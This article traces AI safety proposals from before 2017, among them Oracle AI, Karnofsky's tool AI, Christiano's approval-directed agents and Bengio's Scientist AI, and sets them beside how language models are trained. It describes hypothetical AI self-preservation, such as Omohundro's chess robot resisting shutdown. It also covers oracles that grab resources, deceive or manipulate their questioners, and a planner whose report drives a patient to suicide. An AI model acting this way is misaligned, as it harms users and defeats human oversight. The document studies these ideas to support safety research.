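# AI safety proposals before 2017 that partly anticipated predictive and imitative AI

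## What a language model is, and what AI safety writers before 2017 expected

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of its early literature was written when no machine could hold a conversation for long, so writers had to reason about systems that nobody had built. Most of them pictured an agent, a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on the world. By contrast, the strongest general-purpose systems of 2026 are language models, neural networks that developers first train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

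A few proposals from 2011 to 2016 described something closer to a language model. The proposed machines would answer questions, report predictions, or do what a person would do or approve of. To judge how close they came, readers need to know how developers make a language model and what picture of AI the proposals departed from.

### How developers make a language model

The first and broadest stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of recorded data. People don't have to label text for this, because the next word, which the model learns to predict, is already there. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes Dolma, an openly published collection of training text that holds three trillion tokens, which are chunks of text, mostly whole words. Pages from Common Crawl, an archive of the public web, make up 85.3% of Dolma.

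Take the opening "The study found that". In Barolo's example a model might give "participants" an 8% chance of coming next, "women" 6%, "men" 5% and "students" 3%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Suppose the document in fact continues with "women". The training program scores the prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true word, here −ln(0.06), or about 2.8. Had the true word been "students", the penalty would have been −ln(0.03), about 3.5. The program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly, so that "women" would get a little more than 6% after those words, and moves on to the next position. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity that pretraining maximises as

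L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account, and Θ stands for the parameters. Nothing in the sum refers to what a prediction might bring about. The documents already exist, and whatever the model predicts at one position, the program feeds it the true word before the next. Only when people use the finished model does its own output matter to what follows. Software then picks a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

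*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) offers an explanation of how such a narrow exercise can produce a system that writes code: what people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a network that predicts text well needs some model of the world in which people wrote it. The paper also lists rival accounts of what goes on inside such a network, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to an agent that pursues its own aims. The formula specifies what developers reward in pretraining, but not what mechanism the network ends up with.

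Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Given an instruction, it may continue as if the instruction were a line in a document, and it reproduces the errors and abuse in its data. Developers therefore train it on worked examples, each an instruction with a good response. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now only in text of this kind. InstructGPT, an early model from OpenAI, learned from roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human writers, according to Barolo. Later models often learn from millions, many of them machine-written.

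Examples show a model how to respond, but not which of two passable responses is better, so developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare several responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, is trained on these comparisons to estimate how much people would like any given response. The language model then produces responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, within limits that keep the model's language fluent. The language model is therefore trained on an imperfect prediction of human judgement. Barolo notes that the method encourages flattery, because annotators tend to reward an agreeable assistant.

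Some developers now let another AI model do part of the judging, but people still do some of it. In the document that accompanied Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) reports that crowd workers help to improve its models by choosing between responses. The same document lists text generated by other models among the training data, so "recorded human text" no longer quite describes what these systems learn from.

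The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks, which needs no human judgment where a program can check the result, such as whether code compiles or the answer to a sum is correct. The checker returns +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. In one common method, which van Duijn and colleagues describe, the model produces several answers to one problem and the training program compares them. If one answer in four is right, the average reward is −0.5. The right answer is 1.5 above that average and each wrong one is 0.5 below it, so the update makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. OpenAI, in its published account of the GPT-5.6 model, credits reinforcement learning with teaching its models to reason. This stage moves the model some way from pure prediction because developers reward what an output achieves, whether or not a person would have written it.

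A language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, van Duijn and colleagues' term for a program that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the commands it writes. In Barolo's example, someone asks about today's weather in Vienna. The model writes a structured request for a weather lookup, and the surrounding software runs the lookup and adds the result to the text, which the model then continues. Requests to run a program or send a message work the same way.

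### The agent with a utility function

Much of the safety writing of 2008 to 2014 came from two small institutions. One was the Singularity Institute, a research charity that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. The other was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed and where Stuart Armstrong was a researcher. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces MIRI's concern about AI to I. J. Good. In 1965 Good proposed that a machine smart enough to make itself smarter would find ever more ways to do so and leave human intelligence far behind, which he called an "intelligence explosion".

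The machine that these writers had in mind came with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as high as possible. Since outcomes are uncertain, the agent weighs them by their probability. For each action a open to it, it works out

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

where o runs over the possible outcomes and U(o) is the number attached to each, and it takes the action with the highest total. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, state the assumption outright. They mean a future system whose utility function covers states of affairs in the world, and they set aside the reinforcement learners of their own day, which might simply seize control of their reward signal.

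The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the most influential argument for expecting advanced AI to take this form. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions, whatever their original design. The argument borrows from economics. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Decision theorists have proved that an agent avoids such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximising expected utility. Omohundro reasoned that a machine able to rewrite itself would find and repair such flaws in its own preferences.

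Even harmless goals appeared to lead to bad consequences. The lecture version of the argument, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), used the example of a robot that cares only about chess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot expects to win 100 more games if it stays on, and an operator tries to unplug it. If it complies, it wins no more games, but if it resists with a 20% chance of success, it can expect 0.2 × 100 = 20 more wins. The robot therefore resists, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Similar calculations give it reason to acquire more computers and energy, and to protect its utility function from change, since it would win fewer games if it had a different goal.

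In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned these points into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom thought such a machine would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Armstrong later defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation.

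Together, these claims made specifying the goal the central problem. Greater intelligence would not correct a badly chosen goal. The agent would resist later attempts to change it, and if the agent could also improve its own code, people might soon lose the power to overcome that resistance. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore discuss giving the system the right goals before it improves itself beyond human control. They illustrate the difficulty with a thought experiment about an all-powerful genie that will return in fifty years and enforce, to the letter and throughout the universe, whatever moral theory people give it. Told to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with tiny minds that each repeat a single pleasant experience. Similarly, a machine with the goal of minimising human suffering could painlessly kill everyone.

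Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that a machine clever enough to do such things might also understand what its makers meant, and still not act on it. People understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. A machine set to cure cancer could likewise understand that its makers would object to kidnapping test subjects and kidnap them all the same, unless somebody had built it to act on that understanding. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that anyone could write out human intentions in full, even for simple tasks, and suggest that a system should learn them from data, still as a goal for an agent to pursue.

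People disagreed about some of this at the time. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online how far AI systems would be able to improve their own abilities. The premise that matters most for the seven proposals comes earlier in the argument, where Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by acting on the world. The theorem about expected utility describes how a system with preferences over outcomes must behave to avoid certain losses, but it gives no reason to think that every capable system has such preferences. Someone could accept all the reasoning about the chess robot and still ask whether people need to build that kind of machine.

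### Seven proposals, 2011 to 2016

The people who asked included insiders such as Armstrong and Bostrom, and three others. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, and came to the subject as a possible funder's critic of the Singularity Institute. Paul Christiano was a student of theoretical computer science for most of these years and later helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI. Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI. In rough order of date, the proposals were:

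- 2011–2012: Christiano's definitions of what one particular person would conclude, by way of prediction from data about that person.
- 2012: Oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, in an analysis by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom.
- 2012: Tool AI, Karnofsky's term for a system that calculates and displays options but does not carry them out.
- 2014: Christiano's approval-directed agent, which takes the action that it predicts its overseer would rate highest after long consideration.
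- From 2015: Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, which earns a score only on occasions when nobody reads its answer.
- 2015–2016: Christiano's work on act-based agents, among them systems that learn to do what their user would do in the same situation.
- 2016: work by Taylor and others at MIRI on systems that imitate the answers people give to questions.

Some of these proposals are designs that an engineer could try to build, while others are closer to definitions or thought experiments. They also address different worries. Five questions help compare them with each other and with a current language model, for which the answer to all five is broadly yes.

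1. Does ability come from predicting recorded data? Writers on utility-maximising agents mostly left the source of ability open. Omohundro's argument ran the same way for neural networks and theorem provers.
2. Is human text or behaviour the data? A network that forecasts the weather also learns from records, but it picks up nothing about how people argue or decide.
3. Does one model serve many tasks? Pretraining produces a single network that can translate, program and answer medical questions. A proposal might instead call for a separate system for each job.
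4. Does human judgement shape the training? People can write examples, rank responses or rate actions. The alternative is to hand the system a finished specification, as in the story of the genie.
5. Does the system end up acting on the world? An answer on a screen changes things only through the person who reads it, whereas a harness can carry out a model's command before anyone has looked at it.

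## Oracle AI: a machine that only answers questions

LessWrong, a forum that carried much of the early writing on AI safety, credits Bostrom with the name "Oracle AI" and describes the idea as a regularly proposed way to make advanced AI safe. The fullest early treatment of the idea is *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines*. All three worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. They turned to oracles because giving an unrestricted machine safe goals had proved considerably harder than expected.

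### The 2012 design

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not tie their analysis to a particular technology, but they assumed that an oracle has a store of background information it can read but not alter, an intelligence module that does the reasoning, and a separate utility function that sets the goal of that reasoning. Such an oracle is still an agent of the kind Omohundro described. It chooses among answers as the chess robot chooses among moves, but its utility function rewards different things from those of other agents, and it has fewer ways to act. Karnofsky complained the same year that such a machine was simply a trapped agent.

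A separate utility function is attractive because engineers could in principle correct the goal without changing the intelligence. Language models lack this separation because their knowledge, reasoning and behavioral tendencies all depend on the same parameters, and further training can change any of them.

The 2012 paper assumes that people would build an oracle in one of three ways. Programmers might code it directly, a simpler program might improve itself until it was capable enough, or artificial evolution might produce it by repeatedly selecting the best of many variants. The paper does not include learning from a large body of text as a fourth way. Its design uses recorded information as a library for a machine that is already intelligent, whereas a pretrained model gets most of its ability from recorded text.

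### The accuracy problem

A utility function that rewards accurate answers needs a definition of "accurate". Suppose a health minister asks what a new vaccine would do to next winter's influenza season. An oracle could truthfully say "It will change the number of infections", list the position of every virus particle in the country, or describe the vaccine's benefits and leave out a serious side effect. None of these answers would be useful to the minister. A good answer has to be informative to a human being, which depends on what people already know, which distinctions matter to them and what they will infer from what they read. To define a good answer, a designer would therefore have to specify human concepts.

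Armstrong and colleagues therefore called accuracy "AI-complete", a term for problems that nobody can solve without first building a machine with human-level general intelligence. This makes the design circular, because the utility function should be specified before anyone relies on the machine's intelligence, but specifying it takes the kind of understanding that the machine was meant to supply.

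They suggested using training to avoid having to define informativeness. People would put test questions to the oracle, and their feedback would teach it which answers were good, since they could recognise an informative answer when they saw one. Developers now do something similar when they train language models on human comparisons, and both methods are limited because testers can only reward what they are able to judge. But feedback has less to teach a language model, which has already picked up human concepts from text. In the 2012 design, feedback had to convey those concepts to a machine that had become intelligent in some other way.

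The authors also divided questions into predictions and problems. "How many people will live in Lagos in 2040?" asks for a prediction. A program could score the answer against the actual population, without any information about what people want. Some predictions change the events they describe once they are published, a complication Armstrong later addressed with counterfactual oracles. "How can Lagos prevent flood damage?" poses a problem, and no single future measurement shows whether a proposed solution is good. For example, moving everyone out of the city permanently would prevent the damage, but it wouldn't be what the questioner wanted. An oracle that solves problems therefore presents the same difficulty as the genie that carries out instructions literally, except that a person can read the plan before it is carried out.

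The three authors held that a machine could not understand language as a narrow skill. A chess program can play superbly and know nothing else, but someone who asks whether a street is "safe for children" relies on the listener to know about traffic, schools and parents. On this view, engineers could not make an oracle by attaching a language module to a specialised calculator, because a machine that understood the questions would already have broad knowledge. Networks trained on text have since turned out to be general systems, which supports this view. But the authors did not foresee that learning language might be a way for a machine to acquire general intelligence.

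### Why an oracle could still be dangerous

The 2012 paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Part of the danger is that an oracle whose utility function rewards correct answers has a preference about the world, so the reasoning about the chess robot applies to it too. More computing power would help it answer, and a shutdown would stop it from answering. LessWrong's entry gives the extreme case of an oracle that works out that it could answer more accurately if it turned all the matter around it into computing hardware, killing everyone. An oracle could also change the world to make its own job easier. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) pictured a universe filled with tiny users whose tiny questions can be answered quickly and with little computation.

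The oracle's answers also have effects, because people act on them. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined a farmer who asks how to harvest grain more efficiently. The oracle tells the farmer to build a robot, and it needs only thirty seconds to finish the program that will run the robot. If the farmer follows this advice, software that no human wrote will be operating machinery. This could happen without the oracle deceiving anyone, but the 2012 paper also considers deception, since an oracle might learn to exploit the psychological weaknesses of the people who question it. Much of the paper reviews and criticises ways of containing the machine.

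### Whether finding true answers requires a goal

Yudkowsky had a more basic objection. People who proposed oracles often told him that a machine that only answered questions would need no goals. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, he replied that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. Very few of the possible responses to a hard question are correct, so a machine that reliably finds one must be conducting a powerful search, choosing what information to gather, which methods to try and how to improve its own code. People overlook this because they don't notice their own searching. Someone who is asked the time and says "7:30" feels no ambition, but has looked at a watch bought for that purpose, using skills that took years to learn.

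Yudkowsky allowed that somebody could build an oracle. But he argued in the essay that a powerful search that does not share human values is frightening whatever its official purpose, and that making one safe would require most of the work of giving a machine good values. Bostrom's interest in oracles did give Yudkowsky pause. He wrote in the discussion below the essay that every year or so he reconsidered how much safety an oracle would provide.

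In the same discussion, a commenter called Shane described something closer to a language model than anything in the 2012 paper. Shane's oracle would take in information, combine it into one huge probability distribution and do nothing more. People would consult it by looking up the probability of one event given another. Shane compared it to an elaborate version of GZIP, a common program for compressing files, on the grounds that compression and prediction are the same task. In theory the equivalence is exact, because an ideal compressor uses −log₂(p) bits for a word it gave probability p. The word "women", which the model in Barolo's example gave a probability of 6%, would take about 4.1 bits. The training program's penalty of 2.8 is the same quantity in different units. A network that gets better at pretraining therefore also gets better at compressing its training text.

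Another commenter expected forecasting oracles, which predict what comes next from past data, to arrive before question-answering ones. The commenter added that putting a question to a forecasting oracle would not be trivial. Users of early language models ran into this difficulty, because they had to phrase a request as the opening of a document that would naturally contain the answer.

Someone named Vladimir told Shane that assembling accurate beliefs is a goal like any other and gives a system the usual reasons to acquire resources. Shane replied that the program updates its distribution and then halts, and has no goal of computing anything more accurately. In a later reply about the "dangerous GZIP", the writer admitted that the argument was not conclusive and that they were missing some important parts of the puzzle, and said the question was what makes some systems invasive and others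 not.

Pretraining supports Shane on this narrow point. It involves a powerful search, as Yudkowsky argued it must, but the training program does the searching, using recorded text, and nothing in that process rewards the network for obtaining more computers. Yudkowsky's direct reply to Shane has held up better. He argued that a machine that can predict the world must be able to predict what a hostile AI would do, so it may contain a working model of one, and that model's output might tempt or manipulate the reader. A language model learns from text by people with every sort of motive and can write in the voice of any of them.

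### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom returned to oracles in *Superintelligence* (2014) and compared them with two other kinds of machine. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad objectives in the world, perhaps for a very long time.

Bostrom argued that oracles, genies and sovereigns differ less in what they make possible than in how people might control them. Someone with an oracle can ask it how to build a genie. A genie could show its owner a preview of its actions, which gives the owner much of the protection an oracle offers. Containment suits an oracle best, because an oracle needs the fewest connections to the outside world. But an oracle does little to stop its owner from asking foolish or malicious questions, and its answers might give that owner enormous power over everyone else. A well-designed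 sovereign could refuse to serve such purposes, but if its makers got its values wrong, they might have no chance to correct them.

Little separates the first two categories in a modern language model. The same network can answer a question or carry out a command, depending mainly on whether the surrounding program acts on the text it produces.

### Scientist AI

The best-funded attempt to build an oracle began in 2025. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, helped pioneer the neural networks that language models depend on. The proposed system would explain the world without acting in it or trying to please anyone. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use the system in research, and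 developers could use it to check the actions of AI agents or to help build more capable systems safely.

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues returned to the subject with a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They trace much of the trouble with current models to how developers train them. A network that learns to continue human writing may also learn human drives such as self-preservation, and training on human ratings then rewards it for its effect on the people who rate it. They cite the 2012 oracle paper as part of an older tradition that tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They aim instead for a predictor that never develops preferences about outcomes, so their design leaves out the utility function that was central to the 2012 one.

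Two changes to training are meant to bring this about. The first, contextualization, rewrites the training data so that most text counts as evidence about what somebody said. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account of the design, ask what would happen if the internet filled up with pages declaring that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to say so too. The Scientist AI's data would record only that certain people made the claim at certain times, and whether the Earth is flat would be a separate, unobserved statement whose probability the system has to estimate. The underlying rule is Bayes' theorem:

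odds that X is true after the claim = odds before × P(claim | X true) / P(claim | X false)

If a group would say that the Earth is flat whether or not it was, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a million pages of the group saying so don't change the odds that it is flat. A surveyor's report that is nine times as likely if X is true as if X is false multiplies the odds of X by nine. Users would then ask whether X is true rather than what a person would say about X.

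The second change is that the training program may reward predictions only for how well they match a fixed body of data, not for what happened after people used them. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out a less obvious form of feedback, in which developers keep whichever version of the system worked best in use. The system may still predict the consequences of actions, including the effects of its own answers.

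Bengio and colleagues do not claim that training under these rules could never produce a dangerous predictor. They argue that it would be improbable, and give a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any one level of fit to the data, before training favours some over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. To use invented numbers, if R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. The claim that both numbers are small needs more defence than the multiplication does. For R, the paper argues that causing a large disaster would take many coordinated errors across many questions, which few predictors would make by chance. For C, it argues that training has no signal that would lead it towards such predictors. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody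 has measured either number for a real system. A critic could reply that training also finds rare and intricate abilities that nobody rewarded directly, and that goal-directed planning might be one of them if it helps prediction.

The accuracy problem of 2012 also returns in a new form, because the system needs to learn what "X is true" means in areas where almost all its data consists of people's claims. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favor the truth because it explains many claims compactly. For example, the fact that Paris is the capital of France accounts for a great many sentences. They describe this as a premise that experiments will have to check. Where a mistake is widespread, "people repeat what they have heard" may explain the claims just as well. They also acknowledge that a system might hold information that never appears in its stated reasoning, so its answers would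 not fully reflect what it has learned.

Before the software around the predictor releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of harm with and without that answer. Suppose these are 3% and 1%. The software calculates the difference in log odds, ln(3/97) − ln(1/99), which is about 1.1. If the developers have set a limit of 1, the software withholds the answer. The same test can apply to an action that another AI agent proposes, and LawZero intends to use the system for this first. LawZero is the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

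Nobody has yet shown a working Scientist AI. The July 2026 paper sets out what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. In November 2026 LawZero's research page presented the original proposal, the non-technical account and an experiment in which existing language models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. The page listed no trained Scientist AI. In July 2026 LawZero announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing for training and evaluating core components, and in September it reported a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Be Giant says it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

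Critics doubt that the design avoids the problems of agents. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a successful version would have the same alignment failures, and doubts that a machine could predict the world without being able to model itself. The second objection responds to the 2025 proposal's suggestion that the system make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. The 2026 version answers this objection by allowing the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, but the design then depends more on the claim that training gives the predictor no reason to prefer one effect to another.

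Misuse is a separate difficulty. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that anyone with access to the system could turn it into an agent by asking it how to reach some goal, following the answer, reporting the result and asking again. Their 2026 safety argument covers neither deliberate misuse nor agents that developers build on top of the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026), which is sympathetic to the design, treats the predictor as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. The interviewer Rob Wiblin suggested to Bengio that Scientist AI was more compatible with agency than people had appreciated. Bengio agreed and said he could have explained this better in presentations that focused on predictors without agency.

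## Tool AI: Karnofsky's proposal and the replies

Karnofsky's complaint that the 2012 oracle was a trapped agent grew out of an argument from the year before. In May 2011, while trying to decide whether the Singularity Institute deserved donors' money, he spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the institute who had helped create Skype. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic ten years later, joined the call. The discussion continued by email for six weeks, and the published record, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), contains Karnofsky's first description of what he later called tool AI.

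### The 2011 exchange

The institute was working towards what it called Friendly AI, an agent whose utility function fits what people want. Amodei thought the division into "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI was so vague that it most likely wouldn't apply to what actually happened. When Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one so unfamiliar that trying to defuse it would set it off. He also suggested that a company like Google or Facebook might change how people thought about intelligent systems within a few years. Tallinn expected such insights to come from neuroscientists and start-ups, and possibly Google. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind current language models.

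Karnofsky asked why an advanced AI would have to act at all. Tallinn feared a "hard takeoff", a jump in ability too fast for people to respond to, and expected it to come from a program that rewrote its own code. Karnofsky noted that once engineers understood how to make a computer add and multiply, computers overtook people at arithmetic almost at once, without rewriting their own code. He argued that if researchers came to understand equally well how to turn data into predictions, they could program that understanding into a machine that would report the likely consequences of different actions without taking any of them.

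Tallinn replied that he hadn't considered this possibility. He checked that Karnofsky meant a new prediction algorithm without "self improvement, unsupervised learning and other interaction with the environment", and Karnofsky did not correct the description. Pretraining is a form of unsupervised learning, which means learning from data that nobody has labelled, so the description ruled out the method that eventually produced general predictors. The rest of the description fits pretraining well, since a model in pretraining does not interact with anything.

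The next day Karnofsky reduced the idea to a program of two lines. Slightly simplified, they are:

`prediction = prediction_function(data, hypothetical_action)`

`print prediction`

The first line predicts what would happen if somebody took a certain action, and the second displays the result. If the prediction function were as good as the one people use, and ran on better hardware with more data, Karnofsky thought the program would amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. He thought it could do harm, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about somebody connecting it to a badly chosen goal.

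### The Google Maps AGI

On 18 May Karnofsky sent Tallinn a longer version, the "Google Maps AGI", modelled on software that suggests a route and leaves the driving to people. In symbols, the program finds

a* = argmaxₐ U(f(a, D))

which means the action a whose predicted outcome gets the highest score. D is the data, f is the prediction function, and U is a scoring rule made for one particular request.

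In Karnofsky's pseudocode, `construct_utility_function` turns the user's request into the scoring rule U. Karnofsky assumed that it would interpret requests about as well as a person does. `prediction_function` takes a possible action and the data, and returns the expected outcome. A loop uses U to score the predicted outcome of every possible action and keeps the action with the highest score. `report` then displays that action, breaks it into its parts, and lets the user see what to expect at different times and under different assumptions.

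In an invented example, a city council asks how to shorten the wait for a bus, so U gives higher scores to shorter waits. The prediction function predicts a wait of nine minutes with more buses, eight with a new timetable and six with bus lanes. The program therefore reports bus lanes as the best option, along with forecasts of cost and traffic. If the council finds the cost too high, it can add a spending limit and run the program again, as a driver might tell Google Maps to avoid toll roads.

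Until the last step, this calculation is nearly the same as the one Omohundro's agent performs. Karnofsky argues that the program is safe because it displays its answer on a screen and because its inputs are limited. Its data and list of possible actions are fixed before it starts, so it cannot gather more.

Karnofsky described the data as a set larger than any human could process, but did not specify its contents. A modern training set fits that description. Reading the three trillion tokens of Dolma at 250 words a minute, without sleeping, would take well over ten thousand years. His account of where the prediction function would come from is much further from what happened. He thought the function was the only part that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and he expected researchers to get it by working out how humans predict and running a pure form of that algorithm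 on better hardware. Evolution had produced the human version through millions of years of trial and error in the real world. A machine could learn chess by trial and error because programmers can simulate a chessboard perfectly, but Karnofsky thought that learning general intelligence this way would require a perfect simulation of the whole world.

Developers of language models avoided both requirements. They adjusted a network's parameters until it predicted recorded text, without extracting an algorithm from the brain or simulating the world. They still only partly understand how the resulting predictor works.

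Tallinn said that the prediction function worried him. He complained that Karnofsky, by defining the machine as an AGI, had hidden every possible problem inside this function. He suggested that anyone with a seemingly safe oracle consider what it would do with an extremely hard question, such as whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. If the machine preferred a future in which it had the answer, and understood physics better than people did, something would have to stop it from causing harm while computing the answer. Karnofsky replied that people routinely estimate what an action would lead to without performing it. He saw the function as a formula applied to data, and computers apply complicated formulas to data all the time without interfering in the world.

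Tallinn and Karnofsky ended by disagreeing about probabilities. Tallinn argued that the institute's work would be irrelevant only if the first AGI was of Karnofsky's kind, its predictions had no side effects, and nobody could use it to build a different kind of AGI. He gave this combination less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky thought that if AGI came, it would most likely take this form. But he thought it even more likely that specialised AI would make the institute's work obsolete first, and quite possible that everyone had "the whole framework wrong".

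### Tool mode and agent mode

A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) publicly explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. One of his three main objections was that it ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both first calculate, from an existing data set D, which action A would maximise some parameter P. An agent then carries out A, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, its likely intermediate outcomes, and which other actions would score well.

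According to Karnofsky, a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone. An agent that maximises P in the world might gain from misleading its operators, since they might otherwise stop it. A tool is instructed only to work out what would maximise P and to display the result clearly. Karnofsky called it a category error to speak of such a program as "wanting" anything. It could still misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first. In his view, though, people could examine its reasoning without fear of being misled, and could use it to test a utility function safely before giving that function to an agent.

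Karnofsky also argued that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI. He wrote that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, including Google Search, Apple's assistant Siri and the chess program Rybka. IBM's Watson had acted as an agent when it competed on *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead display its best candidate answers with their scores. He suspected, without great confidence, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring possible actions before taking one. If programmers can separate the scoring from the execution, they can leave the execution out. He noted that Omohundro had simply assumed the opposite in his definition of AI.

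The post answers three objections Karnofsky had heard in conversation. Some people told him that a tool would need to act in order to collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had, perhaps with a short list of safe ways to get more. Otherwise, he wrote, it could explain what further data would help and leave the decision to people. Others expected AGI to come from a program that improved itself, and thought this process would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky saw no reason why the process couldn't stop after a set number of rounds and produce a better tool. A third group thought somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless probably wouldn't slow down for the institute's safety theory, so the remedy was security against such people.

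A less noticed passage comes closer to how companies now train language models. Karnofsky observed that people rarely separate "intelligent" from "friendly" in ordinary software development. As far as he knew, Watson's programmers could judge its intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and the only test of Siri was whether it helped people. He suggested that any successful design might therefore include friendliness without a separate theory of it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works somewhat like this, because the same ratings reward a model for being competent and considerate. The ratings also reward flattery, so the method gives less protection than Karnofsky's passage suggests.

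### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied later in 2012, with help from Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with the institute. He preferred the name "planning Oracle" to "tool AI", and he denied that such a machine would make the institute's work useless. He argued that whether a system acts or only advises, its builders need a predictive model of the world and a way to ensure that what the model represents as "the user" really is the user. He compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that someone who optimises sales for an orange company couldn't do the same for a banana company. Language models support his argument, since developers use the same network to answer questions and to run agents, so most of what they learn about its faults in one role matters in the other.

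Yudkowsky then identified four components of the pseudocode that he called "magical", meaning that nobody had yet said how they would work. These were understanding what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, finding a good plan without checking every possible one, and explaining that plan to a human.

Karnofsky had avoided the planning problem by having the loop run through all possible actions, which no real program could do. A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,000 years. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. A computer can work out exactly what any sequence of turns will do, yet it took researchers 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. Practical planners such as Google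 Maps therefore take shortcuts, so their plans depend on the shortcuts as well as the scoring rule.

Explaining the plan looked no easier. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planning Oracle might print a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but no one could confirm by inspecting the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted. The obvious remedy of making the program prefer plans that people can understand would require it to score possible explanations, and Yudkowsky thought problems would begin with that scoring.

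He borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter, who had imagined a patient asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts how the patient would react to different reports. One report states that the patient will die soon and that nothing can prevent it. The program predicts that reading this would lead the patient to despair and commit suicide. The report would then be accurate, the disease would be gone and the treatment would have cost nothing, so the report gets the highest score. Other scoring rules also fail. If the program scores only how good the final outcome is, it may print something false that leads the user there. If it scores the user's happiness, it may persuade the user to take drugs.

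The LessWrong discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* contains a grimmer version of the story and a reply to it. The commenter who replied argued that the program in the example is still built like an agent, because it picks its words for their effect on the patient. A tool, in the commenter's view, would tend to choose the answer by one process and the presentation by another, so the wording would not be chosen to make the answer come true. The commenter admitted that each extra condition of this kind made it less certain that nearly all powerful AI systems of the near future would be tools.

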